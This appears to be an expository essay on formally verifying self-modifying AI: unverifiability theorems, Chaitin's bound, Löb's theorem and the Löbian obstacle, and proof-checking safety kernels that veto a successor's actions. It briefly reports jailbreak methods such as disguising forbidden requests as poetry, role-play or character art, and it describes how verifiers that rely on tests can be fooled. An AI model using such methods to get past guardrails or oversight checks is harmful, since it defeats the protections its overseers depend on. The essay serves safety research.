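*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers both fixed and self-modifying systems. Its main theorem for fixed systems is that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AIs "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The result depends on the completeness requirement, which is that the algorithm must recognise every safe system as safe. A kernel doesn't have to meet this requirement, because it can reject some safe systems as long as everything it approves is safe.

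Gumbau Mezquita also replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines does not help. One can check any particular finite machine, though this may take impossibly long. But a self-modifying AI may later run on a different machine. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the statement holds in all finite structures. This limit, too, applies to a method that must handle every statement. A particular claim about all finite machines may be easy to prove. For instance, the proof of the register gate holds for any computer with enough memory to run the gate.

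Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that takes any program and returns its next version. The rule is disruptive if it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The formal definition also requires that a program with no output counts as unsafe and remains unsafe under Φ. If Φ is disruptive and its effect depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status, which some programs have and others lack.

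If a kernel approves a new version only when a sound proof shows that the version is safe, it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Its rule for self-modification is therefore not disruptive, and the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can have this effect, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Whether Löb's theorem lets the kernel obtain proofs about its successors is a separate question.

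Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that certification can last only if a system has stopped changing what it does does not follow, even when Φ is disruptive. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every question with a number other than 7, and Φ adds 1 to all of a program's answers. Φ is disruptive because it turns the safe program that always answers 6 into one that always answers 7. No algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will keep it safe, since that would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever answers 6. But if a system starts by always answering 8, it will next always answer 9, then 10, and so on, and a one-line induction proves that it will be safe forever even though it changes at every step.

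Another theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that judge a system by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. Whatever inputs such a verifier examines at each stage, one can construct a series of versions of the system that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious warning about relying on tests, but it does not apply to a kernel that checks proofs about a program's code. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as PA's proof that 0 + n = n covers every natural number.

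Gumbau Mezquita gives a similar reason for doubting that one AI could supervise another. An adequate supervisor would have to represent everything the other AI might do, which would make it just as hard to verify. A proof checker avoids this requirement too, because it only has to follow the proof the AI supplies.

### Chaitin's bound and larger agents

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a form of Gödel's theorem that can seem to stop an agent from reasoning about agents above a certain size. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

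Chaitin's theorem states that for every formal system T that contains enough arithmetic and proves no false statements about complexity, there is a number L such that T cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

The proof uses a program that searches through T's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. Suppose the program needs 10,000 bits for the search and T's axioms, and 20 more for the number one million. If it found such a proof, a program of only 10,020 bits would have printed the string, so T would have proved something false. T therefore contains no such proof, even though nearly every string of two million bits has a complexity above a million.

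Chaitin's bound applies only to statements that the complexity of a string exceeds some number. Putting it loosely, as the claim that a theorem cannot contain more information than its axioms, wrongly suggests that an agent could prove nothing about an agent larger than itself. Very large programs can have simple properties with short proofs. For example, the proof of the register gate is the same length whether the suggester takes up a kilobyte or a trillion kilobytes.

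Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Chaitin's argument to conclude that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails on an AI system. Vassilev shows that for every checker there is a true statement it cannot confirm, of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. But a checker can recognise that a prompt is harmful without establishing how far the prompt can be compressed. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those the policy blocks, so the proof does not produce any prompt that gets through.

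A truth that T can't prove could lead to a successful attack only if a filter let through every prompt it couldn't prove harmful. A kernel instead blocks any action it can't prove safe, so when T fails to prove a truth, the worst result is that the kernel blocks a safe action.

Vassilev's practical evidence is more persuasive than the theorem. Attackers have disguised forbidden requests as poetry, role-play and pictures made of typed characters. Vassilev cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which such attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. These attacks exploit the ambiguity of ordinary language. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request, so designers lack an adequate specification for proving a filter correct.

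People have also argued from complexity that an AI cannot improve itself without information from outside. A program running in isolation cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, because its original code already fully describes whatever it turns into. A program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size must have a complexity of roughly that size or more. They conclude that an isolated AI cannot get better at mathematics. Yudkowsky replied to this argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008).

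Yudkowsky called the conclusion a non sequitur. Complexity sets an upper limit on how many halting problems a program can solve, but real programs fall far below the limit, and raising it does not make them solve more. Adding random bits to an AI increases its complexity without teaching it any mathematics. Yudkowsky also imagined a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which civilisations of mathematicians develop over trillions of years. Together they would have a complexity of no more than 400 bits, but they would know far more mathematics than anyone on Earth.

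A reply to a later essay, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, adds that the argument would also seem to rule out evolution and the growth of a child's brain. The same discussion suggests that it is more interesting to ask which axioms an AI and its successor use than how complex they are.

### What a kernel must refuse

The theorems do limit which programs a kernel can accept. Suppose T were sound and could prove the safety of every safe program. One could then decide whether M stops on x by running M on x while searching for a proof in T that W, the program that does harm if M stops on x, is safe. If M stopped, the run would end. If M never stopped, W would be safe, and the search would eventually find the proof. Since no program can decide halting, at least one safe program has no safety proof in T if T is sound. A kernel that acts only on proofs in T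 must reject that program, even if it would be a great improvement.

Some fairly natural mathematical facts could cause such a refusal. To build a Goodstein sequence, one writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the one starting from 4 grows enormously before it falls. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

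A kernel might reason in PA and accept a new routine only with a proof that the routine always finishes. It would then have to reject a routine that takes any number and follows its Goodstein sequence down to 0. That routine always finishes, but PA cannot prove it. The designers could give the kernel a stronger system, such as standard set theory, which proves Goodstein's theorem. But Gödel's theorem applies to that system too, and stronger axioms carry a greater risk of being false. If the kernel never changes, nobody can add an axiom later, even one that every mathematician accepts.

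Few practical programs depend on facts like Goodstein's theorem. A kernel, like the Gödel machine, will probably lose more opportunities because proofs take too long to find or check than because no proof exists. Gumbau Mezquita makes this point about proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with its own safety proof. The verifier stays fast, but the AI cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the verifier's limit.

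One kind of unprovable safety claim is bound to arise when an AI builds successors. A program that searches for a contradiction in T, and writes 3 and 5 in the registers if it finds one, is safe if and only if T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so a kernel that requires a safety proof in T must reject the program. A successor that acts on proofs in T raises a similar problem.

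## Why can a proof-based AI not certify its own reasoning?

A successor that acts on proofs in T is only as trustworthy as T. If T were inconsistent, a successor that searched well might find a proof that writing 3 and 5 in the registers was safe. The kernel would have to rule this out before approving the successor, using only proofs in T. But by Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Löb's theorem extends this limit to individual statements, since T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it already proves P.

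### What T cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system T is consistent and includes a certain amount of arithmetic, then T cannot prove its own consistency. T can express its consistency as ¬□(0 = 1), which means "T does not prove that 0 = 1". For such a system, this statement is true but T cannot prove it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorem concerns proofs within the system, and people can often prove the system consistent by other means. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one. The theorem's implications for other systems matter more. The textbook chapter in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that if set theory can't prove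 its own consistency, no weaker system can prove it either. So an agent that reasons in T cannot prove the consistency of any system at least as strong as T, whether the agent or a successor uses it.

A kernel also needs T to be sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. No single sentence of T can express this, because Tarski's theorem shows that T cannot define truth for its own language. Logicians instead use the soundness schema, which contains the statement □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for each sentence φ.

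By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The converse is trivial, because a conditional holds whenever its conclusion does. For example, T proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2" because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, so it cannot prove even that if PA did prove Goodstein's theorem, the theorem would be true.

The result answered a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. T proves □H → H, since that is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, later identified as Henkin.

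### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for the stronger systems considered here:

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite list of lines, and T can carry out the check that each line is in order.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, one can put them together and add B as a last line.
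- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 as a theorem of T, and establishing it for PA takes about a dozen pages of detail.

P1 does not state that every truth is provable. It starts from a proof of A, not from A.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma supplies one, using much the same trick that lets a program print its own code. For any φ, it produces a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

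L resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox. Let S be "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof has the same structure, with "provable" in place of "true", but it needs an extra assumption to get from the provability of φ to φ.

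Assume, then, that T proves □φ → φ. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if".

| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | The diagonal lemma supplies this sentence |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | This is one direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | By P1, since T has proved line 2, it also proves that line 2 is provable |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | By P2, a proof of L combined with the proof of line 2 gives a proof of "if □L, then φ" |
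| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | By P2 again, adding a proof of □L gives a proof of φ |
| 6 | □L → □□L | By P3, if L has a proof, then □L has one too |
| 7 | □L → □φ | By lines 5 and 6, any proof of L leads to a proof of φ |
| 8 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | Lines 7 and 8 together give this |
| 10 | L | Line 9 is the conditional to which L is equivalent |
| 11 | □L | By P1, since T has proved L, it proves that L is provable |
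| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 together give this |

The first seven lines hold for any φ, and only line 8 uses the assumption. If T contained the whole soundness schema, line 8 would be available for every φ, so T would prove every statement, including false ones.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the contradiction 0 = 1. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□(0 = 1). Then T also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a conditional holds whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

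The argument works for any notion □ that satisfies P1, P2 and P3, not just provability, as long as the language can express L. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies it to the logics that philosophers and economists use to model knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. This gives line 8 for every φ, so the agent would know every statement. The standard logic of belief has a weaker axiom, that an agent's beliefs do not conflict. Combined with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

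People who use these logics can reply that their languages contain no sentence like L. Ahrenbach objects that humans understand such sentences, and that logics of common knowledge already include a kind of self-reference, since a fact is common knowledge when it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. The second objection is weaker, because standard logics of knowledge remain consistent when common knowledge is added. They do so because the self-reference in that definition is not in the "if" part of a conditional, whereas in L it is. Still, an agent that could reason about its own code could form sentences like L, so a designer could not avoid Löb's theorem just by calling the agent's conclusions beliefs instead of theorems.

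### Where the kernel gets stuck

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper imagines a parent agent, A1, that considers building a successor, A0. By design, A0 takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads either to the goal or to the null outcome. In the register example, the kernel is A1, the faster searcher B is A0, and B needs a proof of Safe(a) before it does a. The kernel can inspect B's code, and it reasons in T as well. It needs to prove that running B is safe:

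| Step | Statement | Does T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every action a, if B does a, then B has checked a proof of Safe(a) in T | Yes, from B's code |
| 2 | For every action a, if B does a, then □Safe(a) | Yes, from step 1 |
| 3 | For every action a, if □Safe(a), then Safe(a) | **No** |
| 4 | For every action a, if B does a, then Safe(a) | Only with step 3 |
| 5 | If B does nothing, both registers stay at 0 | Yes, from B's code |
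| 6 | Running B is safe | Only with step 4 |

Step 3 is part of the soundness schema, and a consistent T cannot prove it. To see why, let a be the action of writing 3 and 5. T proves that 3 × 5 is 15, so it proves that a is not safe. If T also proved step 3, it would prove in particular that if a is provably safe, then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that a is safe, which would make T inconsistent. The kernel must therefore reject B, and this problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

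The kernel rejects B without having found a flaw in it. B uses the kernel's own logic, and its checking routine may be a perfect copy of the kernel's. To accept B, the kernel needs an argument that *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives roughly as follows: my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, and so its reasoning is sound too. An agent confined to T can't prove that its own reasoning is sound.

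With two registers, B could easily avoid this problem by adding and multiplying its numbers before writing them, as the register gate does. The kernel could then prove B safe without step 3. But this works only because a short calculation can determine whether a pair of numbers is safe. If the action is to start another program that will run for years, there may be no such calculation, and B would have to rely on its proof alone.

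*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a smaller case of this obstacle. A machine may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A, and an assistant it built to search for proofs reports a proof of A. The machine has verified that the assistant reasons correctly in the same formal system, but from the report it can infer only that A is provable, not A itself. Before acting, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already prove that the check will succeed. The machine can face the same problem with its own reasoning. It might have a short proof that it could derive A, along with a recipe for the derivation, when writing out the derivation would take longer than the machine will exist.

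### The Vingean principle

The obstacle disappears if the assistant, B, has to send the kernel a proof before it may touch the registers. The kernel can then check each line itself, so it never has to infer that a conclusion is true merely because a proof of it exists. But this makes B just another suggester. It can't act on its own, and the kernel must be present, with enough time to check the proof, before each of B's actions.

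A parent that approves a successor in advance does not have those proofs and generally can't obtain them. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which engineers could prove will obey certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general running an entire war. The general is useful because it will think of strategies that its makers have not. An agent should therefore be able to approve a successor without knowing its particular actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. They pair it with a naturalistic principle, under which an agent judges building an agent by the same standard as any other action.

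In a formal proof, this becomes a rule about how a parent may refer to its successor's actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* says the parent should do so "only inside of quantifiers", which are phrases like "for every action a". All the steps about B's actions in the table follow this rule. A proof that started "B will write 2 and 6, and therefore" would avoid the obstacle but break the rule.

Arbital adds that the principle applies to an agent's own future reasoning as well as to the building of new machines. A chess program that decides to search for another minute can't predict what it will find, since otherwise the search would be unnecessary. It must still expect the search to help it win rather than lose. An agent that could justify this expectation only by proving that its own future proofs were sound would face the same obstacle.

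### Giving each parent a stronger logic

Since T cannot prove its own soundness, an obvious fix is to let the parent reason in a stronger theory. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, in a form that also covers statements about an arbitrary number: for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). Löb's theorem allows this because the new axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T+1. A kernel that reasons in T+1 can prove step 3 for a successor that reasons in T, and can therefore approve that successor.

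A kernel that starts with T+n can have only n generations of approved successors. For example, a kernel that reasons in T+3 can approve a successor in T+2, which can approve one in T+1, which can approve one in T. That last agent can't approve anything that reasons in T, so the chain ends.

Adding infinitely many axioms allows a longer countdown but doesn't remove it. Let T+ω be the system that combines T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. A kernel that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor that reasons in T+n for any n, however large. But it must choose a particular n, and the countdown then continues from there as before. It can't approve a successor that reasons in T+ω itself, because Löb's theorem applies to T+ω too.

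The systems continue with T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2), and eventually T+(ω+ω) and beyond. Their labels are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. From ω+2, for example, one can go down to ω+1 and then to ω, but the next step must be to an ordinary number such as 5,000, which leaves at most 5,000 more steps. A parent's label must be larger than its child's, so every line of successors is finite, however high it starts.

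In principle, T+1,000,000,000 would be enough for an AI limited to a billion self-modifications. But each successor would be able to prove less mathematics than its parent, as Goodstein sequences illustrate. For each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence from that number reaches 0. PA can also prove that such a PA proof exists for every starting number, because it can describe how to construct them. But it can't infer "for every n, the claim about n is true" from "for every n, the claim about n is provable". PA+1 can, because it includes the soundness schema for PA, and so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

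A kernel that reasons in PA+1 could therefore accept the Goodstein routine, but its successor, which reasons in PA, would have to reject it. Designers want self-modification to make an AI more capable, but here each step makes it less able to recognise good programs. Even a trivial change, such as a quicker way of storing proofs, would use up a generation if it required a new verifier.

### Three repairs that fail

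Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three ways of avoiding the descent before they turn to methods that partly work.

One is to change the test that an action must pass. Instead of Safe(a), the agent would have to prove a new condition C(a), which holds if a is safe or if C(a) is provable:

C(a) ↔ (Safe(a) or □C(a))

The test is meant to let an agent reason through any number of layers of provability, but approve an action only if it is safe. A parent can also accept a successor that uses this test, because □C(a) → C(a) follows from the definition of C(a). Unfortunately, this implication is the premise of Löb's theorem. Since T proves □C(a) → C(a) for every a, it proves C(a) for every a. Like Henkin's sentence, C(a) is provable only because it is about its own provability. The kernel would therefore approve writing 3 and 5, and lose 1,000 points, without any proof that the action was safe.

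Another approach is to number the systems upwards. Let T₀ be T plus the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ be T plus the soundness schema for T₂, and so on. An agent in T₀ could approve a successor in T₁, which could approve one in T₂. No system in the series has its own soundness schema as an axiom, and there is always a next system for a successor to use.

But T₀ and T₁ are the same apart from their numbering. Adding 1 to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. So T₀ proves that if it contains a proof of 0 = 1, then T₁ contains one too. By the soundness schema for T₁, T₀ then proves that a contradiction in T₀ would imply 0 = 1. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem T₀ is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later made a version of this idea work by blocking the change of index, though with some drawbacks.

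The remaining repair relies on the designers' own trust in T. If T proves that a is provably safe, they would be content for the agent to do a. Weaver notes that a machine can be programmed to accept □A wherever it would accept A, and that this solves the problem of the assistant who reports a proof. It isn't enough for a line of successors, because if B acts on a proof of □Safe(a), the kernel can conclude only □□Safe(a), so its test must allow one more box than B's. Whatever fixed number of boxes the first test allows, that number falls by one in each generation, much as it did with T+n.

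So the repair allows any number of boxes at once. Let D(a) mean that for some number k, the statement Safe(a) with k boxes in front of it is true. The kernel and all its successors act on proofs of D(a). When B does a, the kernel can infer that T proves D(a). If B's proof identified k, the kernel could use k + 1 to conclude D(a). But the proof may show only that some k exists, without saying which. The kernel must then get from □D(a) to D(a), and by Löb's theorem, T proves that step only where it proves D(a) anyway. When a is writing 3 and 5 and T is sound, D(a) is false, so T doesn't prove it.

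The same dilemma arises for any other test that T can express. If T proves that any action that provably passes the test does pass it, then every action passes. If T doesn't prove this, the parent can't use this argument to approve a successor.

### What a proper solution would provide

Weaver sets out four things that a proof-based agent ought to be able to do, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft:

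- **Naturalistic trust.** The agent can act on a result from another reasoner, such as the assistant, that it knows to be using T correctly.
- **Reflective trust.** The agent can act on the knowledge that it could prove something, without having to write out the proof.
- **Reflective coherence.** If T proves that every one of the statements φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable, then T also proves that φ(n) is true for every n.
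- **Disjunctive trust.** If the agent proves "A is true or A is provable", it can act as if it had proved A, even when it can't tell which of the two holds.

The logician Cameron Freer suggested the formulation of disjunctive trust, which is close to the repair with any number of boxes. A machine that accepts A, □A, □□A and so on still can't act on "A or □A", because it may be unable to prove any of those statements separately.

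Reflective coherence is the step from "φ(n) is provable for every n" to "φ(n) is true for every n", which PA couldn't take with Goodstein sequences. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether anyone could design a system that always takes this step, and Weaver proved that no consistent system T that includes PA can. Let φ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check will confirm this, so φ(n) is provable. If n does encode such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). T can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove that φ(n) is provable for every n. With reflective coherence, T could then conclude that φ(n) is true for every n, which means that T is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

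Weaver argues that an agent that has proved that every φ(n) is provable could still be entitled to act as if it had proved the general statement that φ(n) holds for all n, even though that statement is not a theorem of T. The agent's rule for acting would then go beyond what T proves, and the designers would have to justify that rule themselves.

### How much depends on the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the difficulty will prevent anyone from building an AI. The post announcing their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", partly because the paper uses a logic that fits few environments outside a computer chip. Yudkowsky compared the paper to an explanation of how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. That explanation is far from Deep Blue, but someone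 who couldn't give it would not understand chess well enough to write a real chess program. He admitted that he could not be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

In the comments on the post, a critic replied that AI might take any of perhaps ten billion forms, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. The critic thought it better to wait until people could see what advanced AI looked like. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because it lets people say exactly what it leaves out. As an example, he said that separating a verifier from a suggester does not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities.

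The critic was right to doubt that AI would take this form. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, which do not choose their actions by proving theorems about them. But the kernel proposal adds a component that acts only on proofs. If that component must approve successors that act on their own proofs, it faces the obstacle regardless of how the learned part works.

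## Does keeping the kernel fixed avoid the problem?

A kernel that never changes avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem as long as it only checks proofs about particular actions. It can also pass its checker to successors if the designers decide beforehand which successors it may start. The obstacle returns when the AI must determine for itself whether a new agent or a better checker is safe.

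### Checking a proof without trusting proofs in general

When the suggester supplies a proof that writing 2 and 6 is safe, the register kernel checks each line of the proof and then writes the numbers. The kernel is programmed to perform action a after checking a valid proof of Safe(a), and it never uses the principle "if □Safe(a), then Safe(a)". Löb's theorem limits only which statements T can prove, so it doesn't prevent the kernel from acting on a proof it has checked.

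The engineers do need the principle, because they want to know that whatever the kernel approves is safe. But they don't have to work in T. If T is PA, they can use PA+1, which adds the soundness schema for PA, and argue as follows:

1. The kernel's code shows that if it carries out an action a, it has either left both registers at 0 or checked a proof of Safe(a) in PA.
2. In the first case, a is safe by definition. In the second, □Safe(a) holds.
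3. By the soundness schema for PA, □Safe(a) implies Safe(a), so a is safe in the second case too.

The engineers need this proof only once, before they switch the system on. If T is standard set theory, they need assumptions stronger than its axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) mentions that the usual way to prove set theory consistent is to assume that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists. This is an infinite number so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists.

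Such a proof can't reassure anyone who doubts the axioms of T, because the stronger system includes them all. But it does show exactly what the kernel's safety depends on. PA can prove that if every statement Safe(a) with a proof in PA is true, then everything the kernel does is safe. PA can't prove that the condition holds, so people have to accept it on other grounds.

The argument doesn't depend on the suggester, the AI's learned part, so the AI can rewrite that part any number of times without proving anything about the changes. A commenter in an online discussion of the Löbian obstacle imagined a robot arm in a box with cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. The commenter asked whether the module would stop the planner from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

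If the change affects only the planner, the module doesn't need to evaluate it, because it will veto the new planner's dangerous plans just as it vetoed the old one's. But in the commenter's example, the AI changes a sorting routine in a copy of its whole program, including the safety module, and then runs the copy in place of the original. The module must decide whether running the copy could lead to a button press. If it requires a proof, it has to prove that the copy's module makes no mistakes. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that proof, even though only the sorting routine has changed.

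### A rule about code

Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Designers can extend this idea to successors. Suppose the kernel's code, K, allows it to start a new program without a safety proof if the program consists of an exact copy of K and a new suggester, and only K can write to the registers. The kernel can compare the two copies of K symbol by symbol and confirm that the suggester's part of memory has no access to the registers. These are facts about code, so the kernel can check them without assuming that T is sound.

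People can then prove by induction that the whole line of successors is safe. The first agent contains K. Any agent that contains K starts only programs that also contain K, unless it has an ordinary safety proof for doing something else. So every agent started under the rule contains K, and the argument in PA+1 covers all their other actions. Only the engineers' proof uses the stronger system. The agents all reason in the same T, so their theory doesn't get weaker with each generation.

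The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the agents in such a line from proving in T that the line is safe. The line can still be safe, and people can still know that it is.

The designers must put the rule in the kernel's code, not among the axioms of T. Suppose they instead add an axiom saying that if a program containing K would carry out an action, that action is safe, and K now accepts proofs that use this axiom. If □Safe(a) held for some action a, a suitable suggester could supply the proof, and a program containing K would carry out a. The enlarged T could therefore prove that □Safe(a) implies Safe(a) for every a. By Löb's theorem, it would prove that writing 3 and 5 is safe, and so be inconsistent.

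### The millionth AI

Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein debated a similar proposal online soon after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released their draft. Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, thought MIRI gave Löb's theorem too much importance. He argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without the theorem stopping them, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs.

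Steinhardt described an AI trying to replace its chooseAction function with chooseAction2. The AI might seek a proof that, after some point, the new function will always yield higher utility than the old one. Such a proof could be impossible for an arbitrary replacement, but the AI can choose one that is easy to reason about, such as one that a finite-state abstraction is enough to verify. More generally, Steinhardt suggested that the AI could require a safety proof with every proposed change. This would exclude some safe changes, but he didn't think the loss would be serious.

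Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof with every change, and that the obstacle had nothing to do with safe changes that lack proofs. Steinhardt had agreed that an AI can't justify a change merely by arguing that its modified self will do only what it proves safe. Yet he seemed to rely on the same argument in expecting the original AI to be safe. He trusted it because it would accept only changes with safety proofs, and he assumed that such changes are safe.

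Fallenstein then asked how anyone could check the millionth AI, whose design neither people nor the first AI would understand. Ordinary verification might show that a loop ends because a counter falls by 1 on each pass. It seemed unlikely to work for a program that builds a program that builds another, which then looks for the best way to use the transistors it finds in the world. That leaves only the general argument that each AI is safe because a safe AI built it, and the first AI would need to use this argument too.

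Steinhardt still found the case too abstract and wanted a concrete example of the obstacle. He said that everything he had seen in program analysis was evidence against it. Fallenstein could offer toy models but not a realistic AI, because nobody knew how to write one down. Fallenstein also imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to improve itself through billions of small changes. Fallenstein expected the emulation to fail or to stop well short of a billion changes, because it couldn't be confident enough in each one. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence. Steinhardt didn't think this example captured their disagreement well. He accepted, with some hedges, Fallenstein's next guess that even if human reasoning can't safely modify itself, its existence makes it likely that some similar form of reasoning is both safe enough and unaffected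 by Löb's theorem. Steinhardt planned to discuss the question with Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on a probabilistic approach.

Fallenstein was right that Steinhardt's general proposal leads to the obstacle. Steinhardt's finite models avoid it, but the AI must build a new model for each change, and the models must describe in some detail what each successor does. The rule about K avoids both problems. People can show that the millionth AI is safe without understanding its learned part, because they know it contains K. But this works only if the AI before it is willing to reuse the old checker, and Fallenstein had in mind successors whose whole design might be new.

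### New hardware, other machines and better checkers

An AI might want to do several things that the exact-copy rule doesn't cover:

| What the AI wants to do | What the kernel would have to prove | Can T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move K to a chip with different instructions | The translated code accepts the same proofs as K | Often |
| Use a faster checker | The new checker accepts only conclusions that T can prove | Often |
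| Act on another machine's report that it has proved Safe(a) | If Safe(a) has a proof, then a is safe | Only if T proves Safe(a) |
| Build a factory for agents that contain K | Whatever those agents do is safe | No |
| Adopt a stronger logic | Whatever the stronger logic proves safe is safe | No |

A move to new hardware is fairly easy to handle. The old and new copies will no longer match symbol by symbol, but the kernel can accept a proof that they do the same thing. That proof needs new axioms about the chip, and those axioms could be wrong. When another machine reports a proof, the kernel can still fetch and check it, unless it is too long.

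The factory is harder. Designers could add a rule for factories, but they would need another for programs that design factories, and so on. Even ordinary maintenance can be a problem. Suppose the kernel has started program B under the exact-copy rule, and B's battery is running low. The rule covers only starting programs, so the kernel needs a proof that recharging B is safe. That depends on what B will do with the power, and T can't prove that B's future actions will all be safe, so the kernel can't recharge it.

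The faster checker was the subject of a mailing-list debate in October 2004, nine years before the tiling draft. Yudkowsky had argued that a Gödel machine would have to prove that whatever a new proof checker accepts is true before adopting it. Goertzel suggested that the machine need only prove that each accepted statement is either true or acceptable to the old checker. Wei Dai thought it should prove that the two checkers accept exactly the same theorems, since the purpose of the change was speed.

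In a message headed *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied that a faster version of a machine isn't necessarily a better one. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed will only double the number of shocks. To count the speedup as an improvement, the machine must assume that it was already working properly.

Yudkowsky then proposed a separate test for new checkers. The machine would have to prove that the old checker would accept any proof the new one accepts, without considering whether the conclusions are true. Some parts would have to stay fixed permanently, such as the connection between the checker and the rest of the machine. He warned that he hadn't formalised the idea and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. Wei Dai replied that no separate test was needed, because the designers could choose axioms under which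 the machine could prove a new checker useful only by showing that it accepted the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he knew of no formal theory of expected utility that covered a machine's reasoning about its own theorem prover.

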